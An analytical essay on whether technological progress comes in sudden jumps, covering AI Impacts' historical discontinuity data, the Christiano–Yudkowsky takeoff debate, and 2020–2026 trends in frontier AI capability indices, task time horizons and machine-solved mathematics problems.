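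One jump occurred in superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the highest such temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. A material found in 1986 reached about 30 kelvin, and in 1987 another, YBa2Cu3O7, reached just over 90. At the earlier rate, that gain of about 60 kelvin would have taken 146 years. It took one year, so the jump was about 145 years. The published figure is 140 years, and rounding the temperatures can explain the difference.

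The last step was a judgement. If the past trend was too short or noisy for anyone to extrapolate it with confidence, the researchers did not call the jump *robust*. These are the ten large robust ones, with sizes mostly from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015):

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
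| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
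| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Many famous inventions are not among the jumps. Penicillin produced no jump in progress at reducing American syphilis deaths, which were already falling fast. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, though that trend was only two years old.

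### Causes

Grace points out that nuclear weapons had several unusual features at once. They used a new source of energy, far denser than any chemical one. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale, and the United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on it. A chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of material, so a bomb a hundredth of the size would not have worked. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the spending may be partly an effect of the jump, because the prospect of a very powerful bomb attracted funding and small yearly sums would have achieved little.

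The jump in speed from transatlantic flight has a simpler explanation. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed that the fastest liner reached in 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of ships if it could have crossed the ocean. It could not fly nearly that far, and although aeroplanes got faster every year, this did not affect the Atlantic record until one had a range of about 1,600 miles. By then, aeroplanes were about four times as fast as ships.

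The intercontinental missile followed the same pattern. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must start at about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic, while the fastest aircraft in the record flew at 288 knots. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aeroplanes could have predicted that the first rocket to cross the ocean would break the speed record by a huge margin.

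Other jumps depended on someone being willing to fund them. Germany used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away and frighten its inhabitants. The gun was too inaccurate for much else, so one with that range may have been possible for some time before anyone wanted it. The businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay a transatlantic cable and kept raising money after the early failures.

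Jumps also tended to mark the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those fifteen, at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 jump to YBa2Cu3O7, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. At that rate, the jump would have equalled less than ten years of progress, but nobody knew the new rate beforehand.

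### What the count can support

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one large robust jump. People suggested these trends because they looked abrupt, so the figure probably overstates the chance that a technology chosen at random will have such a jump. If only one trend in twenty contained a large jump, but people were nine times as likely to suggest such a trend as any other, about 32 per cent of the suggestions would contain one. AI Impacts therefore treats the figure as a loose upper bound. The researchers may also have missed some jumps, because they had data on only part of the history of many trends.

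The size of a jump, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, depends heavily on the curve fitted to the past. Before 1945, the best explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful in roughly a thousand years, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, another eleven doublings. If growth is exponential, with one doubling every 500 years, the jump equals about 5,600 years of progress, not far from the published 7,000. If growth is linear, it equals three million years.

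A large jump can even disappear when it is measured against a different trend, as happened with the *Great Eastern*. The ship weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and reaches infinity at a definite date, better fitted the past sizes of British warships, which the researchers used as a stand-in for ships in general. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. The hyperbola also implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, yet it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

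Whether progress jumped depends just as much on the metric. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in power per kilogram, but AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds no clear advance in power per dollar. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that nuclear weapons cost about as much as conventional explosives of the same power during the war, and that by 1950 they cost about a tenth as much as firebombing for the same number of deaths.

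AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the metrics people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and find many small ones. The trends give this idea some support. In the table below, a "feature" is a quality people value but that is not the main point, such as the size of a ship, while "performance" is close to the main point, such as the amount of cotton a person can clean. The counts include jumps that were not robust.

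| Kind of metric | Trends | Jumps of ten years or more | Jumps of a hundred years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 4 |

The contrast is striking, but it relies on only six performance trends. Overlapping trends also inflate the first row, since four different measures of the height of structures each contributed at least five jumps. The explanation depends on how much effort went into each metric, which the researchers did not measure.

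### Sempere's fifty technologies

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's material on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been looking for jumps. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24 per cent of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be four technologies, or 8 per cent of the sample.

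Although his sample is better for this purpose, his measurements are worse. He relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, and he admitted that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them. Some of his big cases are doubtful. The modern type of transistor was slower and less reliable than its rival when it appeared in 1959, and computations per dollar kept rising at almost the same rate. The jump with petroleum may have been in how much people used rather than in what they could do with it.

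A researcher from the AI Impacts project compared Sempere's list with the project's own. AI Impacts had studied seven of the technologies that Sempere considered plausible big discontinuities, and had found large robust jumps in three. That is a little more than Sempere's guess of a third, though seven cases are too few to be conclusive. The same researcher pointed out that some entries, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies. A jump somewhere in such a broad field is much more likely than a jump in one particular technology.

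Sempere gave AI a 30 per cent chance of a large robust discontinuity, but said he had not derived this figure in a principled way. The most important objection is that people who worry about a jump in AI mostly mean one near human-level ability, whereas Sempere's 24 per cent is for a jump at any point in a technology's history. If that history had twenty stages and the jump were equally likely in each, the chance for any particular stage would be 1.2 per cent. A jump may be more likely near human-level ability, but supporting that claim would take an argument about AI rather than the base rate.

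Another critic thought the exercise missed the point, because with enough archives and hindsight one can find a smooth curve behind almost anything. Large ships improved gradually in European shipyards, but their arrival was still sudden for the Aztecs. This is a fair objection to using smooth curves as reassurance, though the curves are still useful to anyone who can follow them before the effects arrive.

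### Christiano's case for gradual progress

AI Impacts collected its data to inform a dispute about whether AI will reach and pass human ability gradually or suddenly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for gradual progress in an essay, *Takeoff speeds* (2018). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Building a slightly worse version of a system is easier than building the system itself, so somebody will build the worse version first.
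2. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect on the world.
3. The world will therefore already be changing very fast when the extremely powerful version arrives.

Christiano turned this into a forecast that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year. At the recent norm of 3 or 4 per cent, output takes about twenty years to double.

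Christiano debated this with Yudkowsky in September 2021, just after Yudkowsky's dispute with Ngo over abstractions. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, he stated the principle behind his forecast more precisely. He is surprised by giant jumps where many people are already making steady progress, and he expects many people to work on anything worth a lot of money. He called these typical patterns rather than laws.

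### Chess and Go

Chess provides unusually good measurements. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has tested programs against each other since 1984 and rates them in Elo points. A player with a 200-point lead should score about 76 per cent. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equalled four years of progress and came partly from faster computers that the association introduced at the same time. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, after computers had spent decades moving through the range of human ability.

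Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that Go programs needed more than thirty years to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best player. The victories of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, make this progress look much more abrupt. AlphaGo beat the European champion five games to nil in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. The designer of a leading rival program had expected such a victory to be about ten years away.

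In a discussion with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, Christiano estimated how far ahead of the trend DeepMind was. According to that discussion, Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo's strongest successor, from 2017, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. More computing power during play explains at least two of those 11 years, and games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate the difference. Christiano's final estimate was ten years, which is just enough for AI Impacts to count it as a moderate discontinuity.

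Yudkowsky suspected that people had chosen a flattering metric after the event. Christiano answered that his graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014. In 2011 a Go programmer, Hiroshi Yamashita, had also extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was about a year too early. It was therefore possible to forecast superhuman play from the trend, though nobody in 2011 could have been sure that Yamashita was the expert to believe.

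The reasons for the jump fit Christiano's principle fairly well. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before the match with Lee, notes that 15 to 20 people built AlphaGo, while one or two worked on Facebook's competing program. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program. On much more modest hardware, it was only slightly better than its best rival. Go attracted little investment until a large laboratory took it up, whereas Christiano expects powerful AI to come from a field that already attracts enormous sums.

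Yudkowsky doubted that this makes much difference, because a field can be rich while its decisive line of work is neglected. Many companies were spending billions on better software in 2015, but only one was building AlphaGo. The two men later disagreed about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from perhaps a quarter of the experience its predecessor needed. Christiano found the result only mildly surprising, since few people had worked on that benchmark and earlier years had brought twofold and fourfold gains. Yudkowsky replied that the last step to powerful AI might come from a similarly neglected area. Christiano's principle allows large jumps in such areas, so it rules out little until someone specifies how many people must be working in an area before large jumps become unlikely. Christiano offered to bet on specific cases, but the two struggled to find any on which their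 predictions differed.

### Thresholds

Yudkowsky mostly attacked the second step of Christiano's argument, that a slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect. In their main debate, he compared AI to a nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor. Each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation. If k is 0.999, a thousand neutrons dwindle to practically none after 10,000 generations, but if k is 1.001, they grow to about 22 million. If self-improving AI has a similar threshold, we could learn little from a system just below it about what a system just above it could do.

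Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that the nuclear analogy concerns how a single pile behaves as it grows, not how much more powerful explosives became between 1940 and 1945. The table of technologies records the increase in explosive power, so it can't show whether AI has a threshold like the pile's.

Yudkowsky's main example was human evolution. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95 per cent of our brain's machinery, he said, but far less than 10 per cent of our effect on the world. Christiano's explanation is that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make every version of an AI useful. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, which was that a fairly small change to a brain can open up a very wide range of new abilities. He is probably right that such changes are possible, but we can learn little from a single case about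 how likely AI developers are to come across one without useful intermediate versions.

In another conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether such thresholds would show up in AI's effects. Yudkowsky argued that complicated systems often contain hidden thresholds, such as language or culture in human history, and that people expect a smooth path for AI only because they don't yet know the details. Ngo replied that people will fill in whatever gaps the machines leave. He suggested that culture was a sharp threshold for humans because there was no other intelligent species to learn it from.

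A simple example illustrates Ngo's point. Suppose AI does part of a ten-hour job instantly and a person does the rest. When AI does half, each person finishes twice as many jobs, and when it does 90 per cent, ten times as many, so AI is very useful long before it can do the whole job. But human help smooths the early effects much more than the last ones. Going from 90 to 99 per cent raises each person's output from ten times the original level to a hundred times, and at 100 per cent the number of people no longer limits the work.

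Yudkowsky largely agreed about the early effects. He expected people to build industries in which humans did most of the work and AI did one task. He expected regulation to slow even those, so the economy would grow at its usual rate until an AI could operate without it. On his view, steady growth until then is no evidence of safety. Christiano objected that forecasts along the way shouldn't count in favour of a theory that predicts nothing unusual until the end.

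The historical record bears mainly on Christiano's principle about crowded fields, which it supports weakly through the smooth chess ratings, the few jumps in product performance and the cost of nuclear weapons. It also supports Yudkowsky on one point, since the aeroplane and the missile improved gradually until they crossed a threshold in range and then immediately broke the speed record. Anyone who knew the width of the Atlantic could identify those thresholds in advance, but nobody knows where to look for the corresponding one in AI, if there is one. The record has no bearing on self-improvement, because none of these technologies did the research that led to its successor.

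## Frontier models from 2020 to 2026: steady trends and sudden results in mathematics

Jumps in the strength of chess programs are easy to spot because the programs have shared one rating scale since 1984. No single test covers general-purpose AI in the same way. GPT-3 got most four-digit additions wrong in 2020, while the strongest models of 2026 prove theorems that mathematicians had failed for decades to prove. GPT-3 would have scored zero on a test hard enough for the newer models. Epoch AI and METR have each built a measure that covers much of this range.

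### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines benchmark scores by *item response theory*, a method that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. As hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method puts models and benchmarks on the same scale and doesn't require every model to take every benchmark. In a common form of the theory, a model of ability C is expected to score

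1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a is larger for benchmarks that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. If D is 150 and a is 0.1, models with abilities of 140, 150 and 160 should score 27, 50 and 73 per cent. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. It can link an old model to a new one that took none of the same benchmarks, as long as models in between took some of both.

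According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Models without this training gained 6 points a year. Individual scores are less certain than the trend. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 (90 per cent interval 142.6 to 147.3), and two weeks later o3 scored 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). The intervals overlap, so o3 may not have been an improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

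Sources disagree on whether the slope changed a second time, in late 2025. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's help with research. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may instead have been late to gain from large-scale reinforcement learning. By this account, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so about a year later, but neither company has sped up twice.

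OpenAI's later scores fit this account fairly well. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists both companies' results on a version of the index that Anthropic calculates itself. OpenAI's score rose from 149 with o3 in April 2025 to 176.4 with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, or about 17 points a year, only a little faster than Epoch's line. The three models that Anthropic kept for internal use in August, September and November 2026 scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. Those scores rose at about 42 points a year, but three models over three months are too few to establish a trend. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should settle onto a steeper straight line, but if AI's help with research is the main cause, the line should keep getting steeper.

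### How long the work would take a person

METR measures progress in working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent *time horizon* as the length of task, timed by how long a human expert needs, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. To find it, METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. A curve of this kind is

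p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off. With a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1, the model should succeed at 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour ones. Actual results are less even than that. On tasks of one and a half to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

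*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, the rate turned out to depend on the starting date:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
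| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Growth has become faster, since a steady exponential trend would have the same doubling time in every row. Epoch AI puts the acceleration at 40 per cent and dates it to October 2024, soon after the first reasoning models appeared. But the exact rates depend on which tasks are used. The older set gave a doubling time of 165 days for models from 2023, and the new set lowered the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the new set take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those.

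If a task is a chain of equally hard steps, as in the earlier calculation of reachable length, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the horizon. Halving the error rate at regular intervals is therefore enough for the horizon to grow exponentially.

### Models that seemed to break the trend

The first candidate for a jump in 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Its estimated horizon of 12 hours was twice that of the previous leader, which was only two months old. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR's estimate for GPT-5, released six months earlier, was 214 minutes. With a doubling every 131 days, the trend would have reached about nine and a half hours by February, well inside the interval for Opus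 4.6.

Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, is a stronger candidate for a jump. It scored so high that METR warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure above 16 hours. thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, though he thinks Anthropic's internal models rule this reading out. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was not far off the trend on Epoch's broader index. He also objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar for software. At 80 per cent, the curve has roughly the same shape, but the tasks are much shorter.

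No public model therefore stands clearly above trend on both measures. This is limited evidence against a jump, because both measures are least precise at the highest capability levels, where a jump would appear. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the skills needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

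Work inside companies may follow a different curve from either of them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI, and finds that the tasks AI can finish there are far shorter than the benchmarks suggest. At 80 per cent success, the horizon on OpenAI's real work also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can mark them, whereas real projects depend on other people and on unwritten knowledge.

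### From exam questions to open problems

Progress in mathematics looks much less gradual. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard problems with known answers. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest part, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. High-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, as Epoch AI notes in *FrontierMath*, but by the end of 2025 AI was solving problems designed for top experts.

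A steady rise in ability can produce a rapid climb in scores. Suppose the best score on a hard benchmark goes from 5 to 95 per cent in a year, while ability, as the index defines it, rises by the same amount every month. The index's formula then gives scores of 19 per cent after three months, 50 per cent after six and 81 per cent after nine. A curve of this shape can join any two scores, so the calculation shows only that the climb does not require a jump in ability.

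Models then solved problems that no human had solved. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry question open since 1946. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, two conjectures, one 30 years old and the other 153, turned out to be false within a week of each other in July. On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, found with about $2,000 of computing at its own prices. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, after 88 hours.

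The largest batch came on 6 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents solved at least 372 of about 4,000 problems they were given. Each solution used about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by a public model. The problems span mathematics, including algebra, geometry, probability and logic, and experts had failed for decades to solve many of them. For 127 of the solutions, OpenAI also supplied code that guarantees the logic.

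### How a steady rise can solve hundreds of problems at once

Suppose the difficulties of 4,000 open problems follow a bell curve, and a model solves every problem whose difficulty is below its ability. Each generation improves by the same amount. In the first version below, that amount is half a standard deviation of the difficulties. In the second, the difficulties are twice as close together, so the same improvement equals a whole standard deviation. In both versions, the fifth generation solves about as many problems as OpenAI's model did.

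| Generation | Solved in total, wide spread | Solved in total, narrow spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 41 | 2 |
| 4 | 138 | 41 |
| 5 | 374 | 374 |
| 6 | 824 | 1,498 |

With the narrow spread, the first three generations produce two solutions in total and the next two produce 372 more, even though ability does not jump at the fifth generation.

Open problems may lie close together in difficulty, because mathematicians have already solved the easier ones and many of those that remain are just beyond what people have managed with the time they had. A system that passes this limit meets many problems that are only slightly harder than solved ones. Fame is apparently a poor guide to which of them are hardest for a model. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* notes that the October release included 90 of the top 500 open problems, or 18 per cent, while 372 solutions to 4,000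 problems is about 9 per cent.

The effort put into solving mathematical problems also rose suddenly. OpenAI says it tried its strongest model on the Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI then spent millions of dollars on computing. For the October batch, OpenAI gave one model mostly the same prompt for thousands of problems and published the solutions together. If mathematicians had tried every earlier model on the same problems, some of those solutions might have appeared months earlier.

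Counting solved problems also exaggerates the suddenness, because it leaves out partial progress. The October release contained a major advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The advance, which thezvi describes as a huge tightening of the known bounds, would add nothing to a count of solved problems.

By contrast, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes a change that came with one upgrade. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began to produce groundbreaking results. That could be a real threshold in ability, or it could be the step from the fourth generation to the fifth in the table. One could find out by running several older models on all 4,000 problems with the same amount of computing and checking whether the number of solutions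 had been growing. OpenAI hasn't even released the list of problems its model failed to solve.

The mathematician Terence Tao foresaw the general pattern. In late 2025 he told Live Science, for *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that AI would sweep through the literature "in the next few years" and that thousands of conjectures would suddenly be solved, a few of them high-profile. Much of the sweep came within a year, sooner than he had predicted.

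Such a burst can't last if it depends on a stock of old problems. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao compares good open problems to a non-renewable resource that people are mining. In the invented example, the number of new solutions per generation would start to fall once the models' ability passed the average difficulty, even if the models kept improving steadily.

### New theorems from old methods

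The proof of a previously unproved theorem was not in the model's training data, but that alone doesn't show that the model generalised out of distribution. In the arithmetic tables used to study grokking, the held-out sums were also missing from the training data, but they came from the same distribution as the training examples. Many published proofs combine known results in new ways. A model that has learned to do this may be applying a familiar skill to a new case, much as most mathematicians do.

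The advance towards the Riemann hypothesis counts against the suspicion that AI succeeds in mathematics mainly by finding counterexamples. A counterexample can sometimes be found by trying many candidates until one works, which requires persistence more than new ideas. The advance was a proof that, as thezvi reports, a certain function has no zeros anywhere in an infinitely long strip, and nobody could establish that by trying candidates. This doesn't settle how original the proof is, since a long proof can also consist entirely of standard steps.

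The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that, within a week of the unit distance counterexample, human researchers had adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture. Specialists had overlooked this use of the technique, though its ingredients may have been familiar.

A new record in the search for unusual elliptic curves could be closer to the other extreme. An equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b defines an elliptic curve, and mathematicians look for points on it whose coordinates are fractions. A fixed procedure constructs new points of this kind from known ones. The curve's *rank* is the number of independent points needed to construct all the others, leaving aside points for which repeating the procedure eventually leads back to the start. In 2006 Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28, and in 2024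 he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29. Nobody has yet settled whether ranks have an upper limit.

If an AI used Elkies's 2006 technique to find an elliptic curve of higher rank, it would be getting a new result from a twenty-year-old method. The task also suits a machine because success is easy to check. Epoch AI includes high-rank curves in a benchmark of unsolved problems for which a program can check any proposed solution. Intermediate progress can't be checked this way on the harder question of whether rank has an upper limit, but the same is true of many theorems that AI has proved.

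For most of the new results, outsiders can't determine how far the model went beyond its training data. OpenAI published the reasoning behind only ten of the 372 solutions in October, and it keeps its training data secret. After the Navier–Stokes proof, an academic suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. The same difficulty arose with CLIP, but researchers could retrain a similar model without the drawings. Retraining a frontier model without one branch of mathematics, to see which theorems it could still prove, would be extremely expensive, but it would test OOD generalisation far better than any count of solved problems.

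### What prediction loss misses

Pachocki thinks the results in mathematics reflect a more general pattern, in which new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text. GPT-3.5, with a loss of 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, with a loss of 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning. Pachocki proposes that companies use perplexity to agree on limits to development.

thezvi observes that the loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable. The loss then fell steeply in 2026. thezvi also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, which is possible because OpenAI's test set is small.

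In his reply of 4 December, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objection is that it doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds, and Anthropic's models show this as clearly as OpenAI's do. These figures come from 机器之心's account of his article:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
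| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Across the whole table, lower loss goes with higher ability, but the relationship is weaker among models with similar losses. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by only 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. The loss fell three times as much from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, but the index rose by only 2 points. These losses can't be compared with OpenAI's.

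The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. According to a METR analysis cited by 机器之心, OpenAI's loss has fallen 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026 as before, without a similar acceleration in the index. This is consistent with the modest gain of 17 points a year between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Either the recent gains in prediction have done little to improve the abilities that benchmarks test, or the benchmarks don't measure abilities such as the one that produced the mathematical results.

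In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. Even the lower bound requires some care, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. A good predictor has abilities that further training can bring out, but it still needs that training. These figures don't conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss have equal scores, because that finding concerned models that had only been pretrained.

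Training compute has also become an unreliable guide to capability. According to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which now contribute more to capability than larger training runs do. The graphs that started the debate over emergent abilities plotted scores against model size or compute, and much of the progress of 2026 would appear on them as a vertical rise.

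Neither company has published a controlled test of Pachocki's view, which would give several pretrained models with different losses the same reinforcement learning and then the same open problems. thezvi accepts that loss and mathematical ability improved together, but points out that nearly everything about these models was improving at the time. Pachocki now forecasts that further transformative abilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he says he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 by November 2026, so the forecast may soon be tested.
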